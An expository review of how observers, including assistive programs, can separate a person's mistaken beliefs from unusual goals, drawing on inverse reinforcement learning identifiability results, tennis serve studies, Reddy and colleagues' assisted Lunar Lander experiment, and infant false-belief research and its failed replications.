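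Researchers can also fix the rewards and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis in which the server's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form the beliefs can take, researchers can then use the server's choice of direction to infer how he or she thinks each serve affects the chance of winning. Outside sport, few people have a goal that an observer can learn from the rules.

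If the observer places no limits on the rewards, some reward function always fits the person's choices. Rawat and Rust give a trivial one, which sets each action's reward to the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses it. Suppose a woman turns left at a certain corner 80 per cent of the time and right 20 per cent of the time. The rewards are ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61, and softmax with β = 1 turns them back into 80 and 20 per cent. With rewards like these at every corner, all states are equally good to be in, so it doesn't matter where she thinks each street leads. The fit is perfect whatever she believes, but it explains her left turns only as a preference for turning left, with no goal behind it.

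Knowing her beliefs would help less than one might expect. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the exact probability of every choice. They prove that the observer can still pick any function v, giving each state whatever value he or she likes, and find exactly one reward function that has those values and reproduces the behaviour. With β = 1, it is

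r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of choosing a in state s, γ is the discount factor, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Setting v to zero everywhere gives the trivial reward. In general, v can take any value in each state.

Each time the person acts, the terms in v subtract the expected, discounted value of the next state from her reward, then add the value back when she acts in that state. On average, these changes cancel, so they do not favour one plan over another.

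Suppose the observer knows that Ruth is 95 per cent sure the bakery is open. The two sets of rewards below then predict the same behaviour if we ignore discounting, which hardly matters over fifteen minutes. The second set moves the value of the bread from the purchase to the walk.

| | Ruth wants bread | Ruth likes the walk and hates leaving a shop empty-handed |
|---|---|---|
| Setting out | −2 | 7.5 |
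| Buying bread, if the bakery is open | 10 | 0 |
| Leaving an open bakery without bread | 0 | −10 |
| Expected value of going when 95% sure it is open | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Expected value of going when she knows it is closed | −2 | 7.5 |

Some of the ambiguity in rewards is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same best choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so choosing between them is only a choice of units. The two accounts of Ruth differ in more than units, as the last row of the table shows. Amin and Singh call this second kind of ambiguity experimental, because observing the person in other environments can remove it.

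### What the person would do if told the truth

An observer can predict a person's choices without being able to separate her beliefs from her goals. If Ruth's beliefs stay the same, the observer can use either column to predict whether she will set out next Saturday, since both reproduce the choice probabilities seen so far. The observer can even compare plans that she has never tried. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that the trivial logarithmic reward gives the correct difference in value between any two plans, provided that the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. If the person is mistaken about the transition probabilities, the relevant ones are those she believes, so the result is the difference as she would see it.

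An assistant usually needs to know what the person would do if told the truth. If Ruth wants bread, she stays at home when she hears about the closure, and if she likes the walk, she goes anyway. The news changes the probabilities she plans with, so the deposits no longer cancel and the two accounts predict different choices.

In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) work out which "what if" questions have the same answer under every reward function that fits the data. The examples on the right apply their results to Ruth.

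| Change | Do all the fitting rewards predict the same behaviour? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A payoff rises or falls by a known fixed amount | Yes | Roadworks make the walk worse by 3 |
| An option disappears | Yes | Ruth can no longer telephone the bakery |
| A payoff changes by a percentage | Only under restrictive conditions | A lift part of the way halves whatever setting out is worth to her |
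| The transition probabilities change | Generally not | Ruth learns that the bakery has closed |

Correcting a false belief belongs in the last row. Kalouptsidi and colleagues study changes in the world and do not discuss such corrections. But in their model, a change in the transition probabilities affects choices by changing what people expect their actions to lead to, and a correction does the same.

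In practice, different assumptions about rewards can lead to very different predictions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues re-examined a model of how American landowners decide whether to plant crops. The original version set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero because there was little evidence about their size. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated those costs from land prices and rejected the assumption that they were zero. Both versions predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But their predictions differed, and could even point in opposite directions, for a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a fertiliser tax. Assuming a particular form for the rewards makes it possible to predict the effects of more such changes, but only if the assumption is correct.

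Ann and the matching Ben give different weights to each state, but within a state they rank their options in the same order, because multiplying by a positive number does not change a ranking. So both should stay at home if they learn for certain that the shop is shut. But with β = 2, Ben still sets out about 9 per cent of the time after hearing the news, while Ann almost never does.

Weaker evidence also leaves Ann and Ben with the same best choice. Suppose both hear that the lights were off, which is four times as likely if the shop is shut than if it is open. Each multiplies the probability of "shut" by four before rescaling, p and q cancel as before, and staying at home becomes the better option for both. If an assistant instead told them to treat "open" and "shut" as equally likely, going would be worth −3 to Ann and about 2.4 to Ben, so she would stay and he would go.

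The assistant cannot know that it faces only this milder ambiguity unless it has seen choices, such as the bet, that show how the person values the outcome in each state. A record of someone leaving the house does not show this.

Even if we can reliably predict what someone will do once a mistaken belief is corrected, we may not know how much the correction helps them. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that identifying behaviour after a change is necessary for identifying its effect on welfare, but not sufficient. Learning that the shop is shut saves Ann from a loss of 8, but saves Ben, whose choices match hers, from a loss of only 1.14. An assistant that could not tell whether it was helping Ann or Ben would know that the news should keep the person at home, but not how large a loss this would prevent.

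## Observations that tell a mistaken belief from an unusual goal

Ann is 90 per cent sure that the shop is open and values a visit at 10. Ben is only 30 per cent sure but values it at 30, so both expect a value of 9 from going. To tell them apart, an observer has to look at more than whether they set out. It is often enough to learn either what the person believes or how much they value the visit. For example, if the observer learns that Ben values the visit at 30 and gives up once the trip costs more than 9, the observer can infer that Ben thinks there is a 30 per cent chance the shop is open.

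### What the person could have seen

If Ann's bus passed the shop an hour ago and the lights were on, she has good reason to think the shop is open. A record of what people could see, hear or read narrows down what they are likely to believe, whatever their goals. But Ann may have been looking at her phone when the bus went by, and a friend may have messaged Ben about the shop even though he was nowhere near it.

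Even a complete record of what someone saw doesn't show what they concluded from it. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) studied a simulated animal that foraged at two boxes. Food appeared and vanished at random in each box, and a coloured light gave an unreliable hint of whether any was there. Food gave a reward of 1, and pressing the button to open a box subtracted 0.3. The animal planned well, but from mistaken beliefs. For example, it believed that food had a 0.20 chance of appearing in the first box at each time step, when the real chance was 0.15.

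Wu and colleagues gave their program 5,000 steps of what the animal saw and did. The program alternated between estimating the animal's beliefs at each moment and adjusting its assumed rates and costs to make the observed actions more likely. Its estimates of the beliefs correlated strongly with the true ones. But the fitted animal expected food to appear more often and last longer than the real one did, and the program also overestimated the cost of pressing the button. In a familiar pattern, the error about desire offset the error about belief, so the two animals behaved almost identically. Wu and colleagues attribute the error to limited data and expect more data to reduce it.

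### Checking, pausing and turning back

Suppose the effort of the trip counts for 8, and either of them could call the shop before leaving. Calling saves a wasted trip if the shop is shut, so it is worth 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 to Ann and 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 to Ben. If the effort of calling counts for 2, only Ben calls. As long as both would otherwise have gone, how much they want the visit doesn't affect this calculation, so calling is evidence about their beliefs in particular.

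Looking takes less effort than any other kind of check. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes a task in which people watched for events at two locations. Their eye movements depended on their changing beliefs about where an event was likely, rather than on simple features of the image.

Many actions gather information and make progress at the same time, as when someone walks towards a shop partly to see whether it is open. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, Straub et al. (2023) show that an observer can still separate a person's uncertainty from what the person is trying to avoid, but only with an explicit model of the noise in the person's senses and movements.

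People sometimes check things for reasons unrelated to the errand. If Ben simply likes ringing shops, his call is little evidence about his doubts. *Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors* presents a method that uses a rat's choices between two options to estimate how rewarding the rat thinks each one is, how confident it is, and how curious it is. The method recovered the right values for a simulated animal, but for a real rat there are no known values to compare the estimates with.

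A pause or change of direction helps show when a person's belief changed. Someone who wants bread turns back where the bakery's closed shutter comes into view, whereas someone out for a walk has no reason to turn there. A single turn is weak evidence, though, because people also turn back for a forgotten wallet.

### Reactions to the outcome

Ann and Ben will also react differently to what they find. Psychologists use the term "reverse appraisal" for reasoning from a person's emotional reaction to the beliefs and desires behind it. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, a review, writes it as another use of Bayes' rule:

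P(b, d | e, o) ∝ P(e | b, d, o) × P(b, d)

Here b is the person's beliefs, d their desires, e their emotion and o the outcome. Surprise suggests that the person did not expect the outcome, and pleasure or displeasure suggests whether they wanted it.

Suppose surprise depends on how unlikely the outcome seemed, and pleasure or disappointment depends on the gap between what people expected and what they got. If the shop is shut, Ann is surprised because she gave that a 10 per cent chance, but Ben is not, because he gave it 70 per cent. Both expected 9 and got nothing, so they are equally disappointed, and an observer who sees only their disappointment cannot tell them apart. If the shop is open, Ann gets 1 more than she expected and Ben gets 21 more, so the observer can identify Ben by his greater pleasure.

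Real emotions depend on more than this. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* lists other judgements that affect how people feel about an event, including who caused it and whether they could have influenced it. Ann, for example, might look upset because she is annoyed with herself for not ringing. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* reports that observers combine a facial expression with its context only to a limited extent, which varies between people and between emotions. A reaction also comes after the trip, too late to help an observer prevent it.

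### Choices at different costs

While Ann and Ben are unsure whether the shop is open, both stop going once the trip costs more than 9, so changing the cost doesn't show how they differ. Once they learn that it is open, Ann will pay up to 10 and Ben up to 30, so only Ben would make a trip that costs 15. Dividing 9 by each new limit gives the probability each originally assigned to the shop being open, which is 0.9 for Ann and 0.3 for Ben.

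The observer has to choose the cost carefully. If the cost is 9, softmax choice with β = 2 predicts that Ann goes out 88 per cent of the time and Ben almost always, so seeing one of them leave would be poor evidence. If the cost is 15, Ann almost never goes out.

This test assumes that effort lowers Ben's utility by the same amount whether the shop is open or shut. The version of Ben who matches Ann has utilities three times hers when the shop is open and a seventh of hers when it is shut. Effort that lowers her utility by 15 therefore lowers his by 45 when the shop is open, and he stays at home, as she does.

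| | Ann | Ben | The matching Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes at a cost of 8 while unsure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pays 2 to telephone first | No | Yes | No |
| Goes at a cost of 15, knowing that the shop is open | No | Yes | No |
| Goes at a cost of 8 after accepting that the chance is 50% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lowest chance at which a cost of 8 is worth paying | 80% | 27% | 16% |

In the last two rows, the observer can tell Ann from the matching Ben. The observer knows what probability each of them is using, so any difference in their choices must come from their desires.

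*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies this situation in general. In its main example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. The doctor does best to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. A doctor who treats at 20 per cent but not at 15 per cent therefore reveals a c between 0.15 and 0.20.

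Clear-cut cases reveal almost nothing, because every doctor decides them the same way. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a traveller with a negative result from a perfectly accurate test for a dangerous disease, whom nobody would quarantine. People may disagree about a traveller who has symptoms and no test result, and their decisions show how they weigh freedom against public health. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if the decision-maker always knows the right answer, no number of decisions is enough to determine c. With uncertain cases, log(2/δ)/(p × ε) decisions are enough to find c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, where p measures how many cases fall close to the threshold. If patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence.

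The analysis also covers a doctor who ignores some of the evidence. If the observer knows that the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, finding c is about as easy as before. If the observer doesn't know which evidence the doctor ignores, the observer can still find c under a further technical condition, but the number of decisions required grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

All of this assumes that the doctor and the observer both know the true probabilities. Suppose a doctor's threshold is 0.2 but she underestimates every risk by half. She will start treating when the true risk reaches 0.4, and the observer will wrongly infer that c is 0.4. Uncertainty makes a person's preferences easier to infer only when the observer already knows what the person believes.

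### Several tasks that share the same beliefs

One way to learn a person's mistaken beliefs is to watch the same person pursue different goals. Someone who misunderstands a set of controls will misunderstand them whatever the destination. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use tasks with known goals to learn how a person thinks the controls work, then use those beliefs to interpret what the person does when the goal is unknown.

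Let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability the user gives to reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. Reddy and colleagues' program looks for the T that makes the user's recorded actions as likely as possible, by minimising

−Σᵢ Σ log πᵢ(a | s)

subject to, for every task i, state s and action a,

Qᵢ(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′)]

The inner sum in the first line runs over the recorded actions in task i, and the sum in the second runs over the possible next states. Rᵢ is the known reward for the task, γ is the discount factor, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the total value the user expects from taking action a in state s. The user's choice probabilities πᵢ are softmax in Qᵢ with β = 1. The corresponding value of being in state s is Vᵢ(s) = log Σ e^(Qᵢ(s, a)), where the sum is over actions. The constraint requires the values in every task to follow from the same beliefs. The program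 penalizes violations of this constraint rather than enforcing it exactly.

With only one training task, the method can fail completely. If the user is always heading for the same target, the program can fit any button press by attributing to the user the belief that every button leads there. Adding tasks with other targets rules out this explanation, because the same beliefs must then account for the user's actions in every task. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting T to results that some real action could produce. In simulations on a grid of 49 squares, where the user had the direction buttons mixed up, the program learned the user's beliefs more accurately as the number of training targets rose.

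The program can then help with a task whose goal it doesn't know. When the user takes action aᵤ, the program works out what the user expects to happen and carries out the action a that minimises

KL( T(s′ | s, aᵤ) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and T_real describes how the controls actually work. If the user presses "left" to go left but that button moves the machine down, the program issues whichever command moves it left. This requires only information about where the user wants to be next. To infer a longer-term goal, Reddy and colleagues gave the learned beliefs to an inverse reinforcement learning program. In simulation, this program recovered the user's rewards accurately, whereas a version that assumed the user understood the controls did not.

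The method of Reddy and colleagues needs training tasks with known goals. They say it could in principle work with unknown rewards, but that this usually makes the correct beliefs too difficult to learn in practice. On the grid, another method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than theirs.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on people with *Lunar Lander*, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites served as a separate task. Twelve participants each played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, and the order varied. The program searched 100 random settings of the game's physics for the one under which the participants' unassisted play would have made the most sense. It chose a game that ran more slowly than the real one, which fits the impression that players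 underestimated gravity.

With help, the participants landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They also made 84 control actions a minute, up from 18, and flew 30 per cent more slowly on average. Their own ratings, out of 7, changed as follows.

| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
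| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |

These results are good evidence that the help worked, but weaker evidence that the program had found what the players believed. A player who understood the physics but had slow reactions would also do better in a slower game. Reddy and colleagues didn't measure the players' beliefs independently, and they treated the success of the help as a sign that the estimate was accurate. The program also arrived at the same setting for every participant, so the study doesn't show that it can detect one person's particular misunderstanding.

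Matching effects also requires a real action that has the effect the user expected. It can correct a mixed-up joystick, but it can't help Ruth, because no route will take her to a bakery that is still open.

Desires can carry over between tasks too. Doering and colleagues' network was much worse at predicting a simulated pedestrian's destination when they removed its estimates of his preferences. The difference was largest early in a trip, when his path so far provided little evidence of where he was going.

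### When the goal is not in doubt

In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) assumed that leading professionals want to win and estimated their beliefs about their serves. A server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. From match records, Anderson and colleagues estimated how often each kind of serve goes in and how often the server then wins the rally. They also estimated what a server would have to believe about those chances for his choices to make sense.

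Anderson and colleagues found large differences between the two. If Rafael Nadal had chosen the best direction for every serve to Novak Djokovic, and Djokovic had not adapted, Nadal would have won an estimated 91.5 per cent of his service games instead of 71 per cent. They conclude that servers lose these extra games mainly because they have wrong beliefs about the two players' strengths and weaknesses, not because they are unable to choose well given those beliefs.

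That conclusion depends on how far ahead the server plans. Anderson and colleagues tested whether servers try to win the whole service game, only the current point, or only the current serve. Nadal won 79 per cent of his service games against Roger Federer. If he was planning for the whole game, the beliefs that best explain his serves imply that he would win only 64 per cent. If he was planning one point at a time, they imply 81 per cent. Anderson and colleagues reject whole-game planning for almost every pair of players, partly because it implies that the servers are so pessimistic. They therefore had to judge which mistaken beliefs were plausible, even though they took the server's goal of winning as known.

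There may also be less error to explain than Anderson and colleagues suggest. In *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) analysed nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates were remarkably close to what game theory predicts for players who serve as well as possible. Anderson and colleagues think earlier tests missed the errors because those tests did not account for the direction of a player's previous serves. When they left this out of their own tests, they usually found no significant differences in win rates between directions.

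### What people say

Asking is often easier. If Ann says she thought the shop was open, the observer learns about her belief without assuming anything about what the visit is worth to her. An honest statement can therefore distinguish her from the matching Ben, who makes the same choices.

However, people's statements don't always match what they do. In *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve*, Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues (2026) asked eight college players to point out the best places to aim their serves. The players then hit 567 serves at these targets, which were marked with tape. Sandholtz and colleagues compared each target with the centre of the serves aimed at it, treating first and second serves separately. In 57 of 64 comparisons, the stated target was closer to the edge of the service box, and so riskier, than the centre of the serves.

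The serves were also much closer than the stated targets to the places that Sandholtz and colleagues calculated to be best. An observer who relied on what the players said would think them more mistaken than their play suggests. But the gap between the stated targets and the serves may exist because the players quietly aimed for safer spots, or because they aimed at the tape and missed in a consistent direction.

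What people want may also affect what they report. The food-truck model doesn't allow for wishful thinking, but an experiment can test for it by changing what people want while keeping the evidence the same. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), participants judge which of two urns they are dealing with in 27 scenarios, presented in two blocks. They have no reason to prefer either urn in one block, and are better off if it is urn X in the other. If someone reports a higher probability of X when they would benefit from it, given the same evidence, the desire has influenced the report.

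### What people do once they know

When the neighbour tells Ruth about the closure, Ruth's response shows whether she wanted bread or the walk. Similar news would not distinguish Ann from Ben, because both stay at home if the shop is shut. The observer needs a fact, or a fact combined with a cost, for which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

Mathematical results support this approach. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that an observer can recover someone's rewards, up to a constant, after watching the person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects. News about the bakery creates a second environment of this kind if the person accepts it. But the observer has to know what she believes in each environment, including whether she accepted the news.

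Ruth may still set off after her neighbour tells her that the bakery has closed. She was 95 per cent sure that it was open, and suppose she thinks he is nine times as likely to say it has closed if that is true than if it is false. Her confidence then falls only to 68 per cent. If bread is worth 10 to her and the walk is a loss of 2, going is still worth about 4.8. If the neighbour assumes that she believed him, he will conclude that she likes the walk. He would do better to ask whether she believed him, or to see whether she turns back when she sees the bakery's closed shutter.

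## What infants and children infer about a person who holds a false belief

Psychologists usually use a short story to test whether a child understands false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves the marble to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it when she returns. Children reliably give the right answer, the basket, from about age four.

The child in this test knows what Sally wants and has to predict what she will do, but a helper often has to infer what someone wants from what they are doing. If Sally comes back and starts pulling at the lid of the basket, she may want the marble or the basket itself, and which is likelier depends on whether she saw Anne move the marble. Ruth's neighbour has to make the same kind of inference when Ruth sets out for the closed bakery. Two well-known studies suggest that infants can do this long before they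 pass the classic test, but other researchers have had trouble repeating the results.

### Helping a man open the wrong box

In *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm*, Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009) designed a task that doesn't require the child to speak. A woman teaches the child to lock and unlock two boxes with a wooden pin. A man then comes in with a stuffed caterpillar, plays with it and puts it in one of the boxes.

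In the false-belief condition, the man says he has forgotten his keys and leaves the room. The woman invites the child to play a trick on him, moves the caterpillar to the other box and locks both boxes. In the true-belief condition, he stays and watches her move it, but looks away to tie his shoes whenever she locks a box. In both conditions, he then goes to the box where he first put the caterpillar, pulls twice at the lid without opening it, and sits back looking puzzled and disappointed.

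If he missed the move, he probably wants the caterpillar, and the child should fetch it from the other box. Opening the empty box for him would be taking his action too literally. If he saw the move, he must want the empty box for some other reason, and a child who brings him the caterpillar has wrongly assumed that he is mistaken.

Buttelmann and colleagues gave the task to two-and-a-half-year-olds, then to 18-month-olds and 16-month-olds. They recorded which box each child opened or touched first.

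| Age | Man missed the move: child chose the box with the toy | Man saw the move: child chose the box he had tried |
|---|---|---|
| 2½ years | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| 18 months | 18 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| 16 months | 20 of 25 | 14 of 25 |

The two conditions differed significantly at every age. But when the man had seen the move, the 16-month-olds chose almost evenly between the boxes. Buttelmann and colleagues suggest that these infants may have found the caterpillar hard to resist or still been learning how to help.

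The children's gestures and comments followed the same pattern. Seven of the two-and-a-half-year-olds tried to tell the man where the caterpillar was when he had missed the move, compared with one when he had seen it. Another child told him as soon as he walked in, then opened the box he was pulling at, apparently because she assumed that he now knew. Buttelmann and colleagues left her out of the results because telling him had in effect put her in the condition where he knew about the move.

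The table includes only infants who helped without a parent going with them. Among the 18-month-olds, another 18 did nothing and 10 helped only when a parent went with them. Among the 16-month-olds, these numbers were 26 and 22. Including the infants who went with a parent changed the percentages only slightly.

### Which object is the "sefo"?

*Seventeen-month-olds appeal to false beliefs to interpret others' referential communication* (Southgate, Chevallier and Csibra, 2010) tested whether a speaker's false belief changes what infants think she is asking for. An experimenter let each infant handle two unfamiliar objects, the spout of a watering can and a lemon squeezer. She then put them in separate boxes and left. A second experimenter crept out from behind a curtain, swapped the objects and hid again.

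The first experimenter then came back, pointed at one of the closed boxes and told the infant there was a "sefo" in it. She opened both boxes without looking inside and asked for the sefo. If she didn't know about the swap, she must have meant the object she had put in the box she pointed at, which was now in the other box. In the true-belief condition, she returned in time to watch the second experimenter put the objects in their new boxes, so she must have meant the object now in the box she pointed at.

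| Experiment | Speaker missed the swap: infant chose the other box | Speaker saw the swap: infant chose the box she pointed at |
|---|---|---|
| 1. She asks for "the sefo" | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| 2. She asks for "it" | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| 3. She changes her opening question | 9 of 12 | not tested |

The third experiment addressed a possible flaw in the first two, in which the experimenter had begun by asking, "Do you remember what I put in here?" An infant who took that question literally could choose the original object without thinking about what the experimenter knew. When she asked "Do you know what's in here?" instead, the result hardly changed.

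Southgate and colleagues also checked that the experimenter wasn't giving the answer away. Someone who watched 12 clips of her pointing and talking guessed correctly in only six of them whether she had seen the swap.

### Attempts to repeat the results

In *Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind* (2018), Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues repeated the caterpillar task with 28 children aged 20 to 32 months. Buttelmann visited their laboratory and commented on videos of their procedure. He advised them to loosen the locks so that the boxes would rattle and to stuff the toy with noisy plastic foil.

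When the adult had missed the move, 13 of 14 children directed her to the toy, including two who first opened the empty box to show her. When she had seen the move, eight of 14 went to the toy and only six helped with the box she was trying to open. The difference between the conditions was not significant on a two-tailed test (p = 0.077). The Bayes factor was 2.81, which means the data were 2.81 times as likely if the original effect was real as if there was no effect, and this is too close to 1 to settle the question.

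The children in this experiment fetched the toy for a mistaken adult, but they didn't reliably act differently for an adult who wasn't mistaken. Fetching the toy is therefore no evidence that they considered the adult's belief, because they might have fetched it whatever she knew.

A looser replication at another laboratory tested 41 infants aged 18 months and then a sample of 97, and neither experiment reproduced the original result. Priewasser and colleagues also mention a 2013 conference poster by Fizke, Butterfill and Rakoczy that reported similar results to the original, but with a noticeably different procedure.

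The pointing task has done no better. Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018), in *How (not) to measure infant Theory of Mind*, gave it to 24-month-olds. When the speaker had seen the swap, 71 per cent of 28 children chose the box she pointed at on the first trial. When she had not seen it, 63 per cent of 32 children still chose the box she pointed at, although the object she meant was in the other one. The first figure suggests that the children understood the request, but the second suggests that many simply followed her finger.

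In the original experiments, 28 of 36 infants chose the other box when the speaker had missed the swap. In the replication, 12 of 32 children did. The combined total is 40 of 68, or 59 per cent, which could easily be chance. FORRT's *Seventeen‐month‐olds appeal to false beliefs to interpret others' referential communication*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists another failed replication, in which Wenzel and colleagues tried the task in 2020 with several age groups and found evidence of false-belief understanding only in adults.

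Buttelmann, Southgate and the psychologist Renée Baillargeon replied to the failed replications in a commentary that pointed to differences in procedure. Dörrenberg and colleagues did test older children, give them a looking task first and run up to three rounds with each child. But being older should have made the task easier for the children, and the first round alone gave no better result. The argument is even weaker against Priewasser and colleagues, because Buttelmann took part in their preparations. Fifteen researchers, several of whom had run failed replications, answered the commentary in *Do infants understand false beliefs? We don't know yet* (Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues).

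Results with older children can be more stable. Barone, Wenzel and colleagues tested 81 children, aged 40 months on average, and replicated an earlier study of how children look and act towards someone with a true or false belief. But many children that age are also close to passing simplified versions of the verbal test.

### What the ManyBabies 2 project tested

Much of the debate about infants concerns a different measure, anticipatory looking, which records where a child looks just before someone acts. It shows what the child expects the person to do, without requiring the child to work out what the person wants or to help.

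This measure has also had failures. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 children aged 24 to 26 months with the original films, and two of the original researchers took part. Only about half the children looked towards the place where the person was about to act, even when they could predict the action without considering a belief. Because the test did not reliably detect these simple predictions, it provides only weak evidence about whether children make predictions that depend on false beliefs.

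ManyBabies 2, a collaboration between many laboratories, therefore first tested something simpler than false belief. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports its first main study, with 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. Participants watched animations in which one character chases another, who hides near one of two exits. The chaser either knows where the other is hiding or doesn't. A viewer who takes this into account should look towards the correct exit when the chaser knows, and show less preference, or none, when the chaser doesn't.

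The adults did this. The toddlers looked towards the hiding place in both conditions, and Zimmer, a member of the project, reports in a doctoral thesis that they did so more strongly when the chaser was ignorant, which is the opposite of the prediction. Zimmer thinks the animations may partly explain this result, because the timing differed between conditions and the task may have been too demanding. The toddlers did anticipate the chaser's action in simpler trials, so the measure seems to work at this age.

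The result counts against the idea that toddlers spontaneously use what others know to predict their actions, but it doesn't directly test the caterpillar or sefo findings, because nobody in the study held a false belief or needed help. It would be easier to discount the result if children who passed one kind of test also tended to pass another. To check this, Dörrenberg and colleagues gave the same children looking and pointing tasks and found no systematic correlations between the false-belief measures.

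### Why might a child fetch the toy?

Buttelmann and colleagues argue that children must be attributing a false belief to the man. A child who thought only that he didn't know where the caterpillar was would have no reason to fetch it, since he is pulling at a different box and might want that box open. And if children fetched the caterpillar because they liked it, they would fetch it just as often when he had seen the move. On this view, children infer that he thinks the caterpillar is in the box he is pulling at, and from that they infer what he wants.

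Infants help on purpose, so Cognition and Culture's *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?* treats the result as a serious challenge to psychologists who think infants' sensitivity to false beliefs affects only where they look.

Priewasser and colleagues object that the two conditions differ in more than the man's belief. Only one includes a trick, which draws attention to the toy and may look like the start of a game of hide-and-seek. In that condition the man also leaves while he is playing, so he probably wants to keep playing when he returns. In the other, he sits and watches someone else move the toy without complaint, as if it weren't his or he had lost interest. A child could therefore guess what he wants before he touches either box.

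They call this kind of reasoning teleology. The child looks for facts that make an action worthwhile, without considering how the other person sees them. If it rains on a birthday party, the cake would be better under a shelter, and anyone who knows where the shelter is has a reason to carry it there. Similarly, the child reasons that the man was happy playing with the toy and the toy is in the second box, so it would be good to get it out for him.

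To separate the two explanations, Priewasser and colleagues added a third box that had never held the toy. The adult missed the move as before, then tried to open this third box. A child who reasons from her belief should help her open it, because she has no reason to think the toy is there. A child who has already decided that she wants her toy should direct her to it. Of the 24 children who chose either the third box or the one holding the toy, 18 went to the toy. Fewer children did so when the adult had watched the move before trying the third box, so they weren't fetching the toy regardless of what had happened.

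They calculate that this result favours teleology over belief attribution by more than 20,000 to 1. The figure depends on a benchmark from the original study, where only 7 of 37 children fetched the toy for an adult who had seen the move. In their own two-box experiment, 8 of 14 did. If we use that rate for belief attribution, keep the original 28 of 37 for teleology and treat both as exact, the ratio falls to about 5 to 1. Children were also drawn to whichever box stood in the middle, and a child who does think about beliefs might think the adult has forgotten where she put the toy. The experiment still favours teleology, but by much less than they calculated.

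Priewasser and colleagues describe an earlier variation that is even harder to interpret. The adult tried to open the box that held the toy, although she should have thought it was empty. Three- to five-year-olds helped her find the toy as often as in the usual false-belief condition. The experimenter had expected children who considered the adult's belief to direct her to the empty box instead. But Priewasser and colleagues point out that someone who wants to open a box she thinks is empty does not necessarily want just any empty box.

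A third explanation is that infants keep a record, which psychologists call registration, of where a person last saw each object. Low, Apperly and colleagues (2016) argue in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults* that people have more than one system for understanding minds, each with its own model of mental states. Registration could belong to a quick, early system that links people to objects and places without representing what anyone thinks is true. Registration explains the caterpillar result well, since the man last saw the caterpillar in the box he is pulling at. It also explains the sefo result, since the speaker last saw one particular object in the box she points at.

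Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) raise the still simpler possibility that a child could pass some tasks just by noticing whether someone knows or doesn't know. Southgate and colleagues doubt that this could lead infants to the right object in their task. But there were only two boxes, so an infant who assumed that an uninformed adult would point at the wrong one would choose the other. Adding a third box with a third object would test this, because assuming that the adult was wrong would still leave two boxes to choose from. Knudsen and Liszkowski (2012) designed a task to separate false belief from ignorance and found that 18-month-olds warned an adult who was about to act on a mistaken belief. Those infants still only had to predict what the adult would do, because they already knew her goal.

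Buttelmann, Over and colleagues (2014) tried to rule out the possibility that infants succeed by following simple rules about location. They used a box for toy blocks that actually contained a spoon. An adult who reaches for the box without having looked inside presumably wants a block. No object moves while the adult is away, so the infant can't succeed by remembering where the adult last saw it. Buttelmann and colleagues concluded that 18-month-olds understood the adult's false belief.

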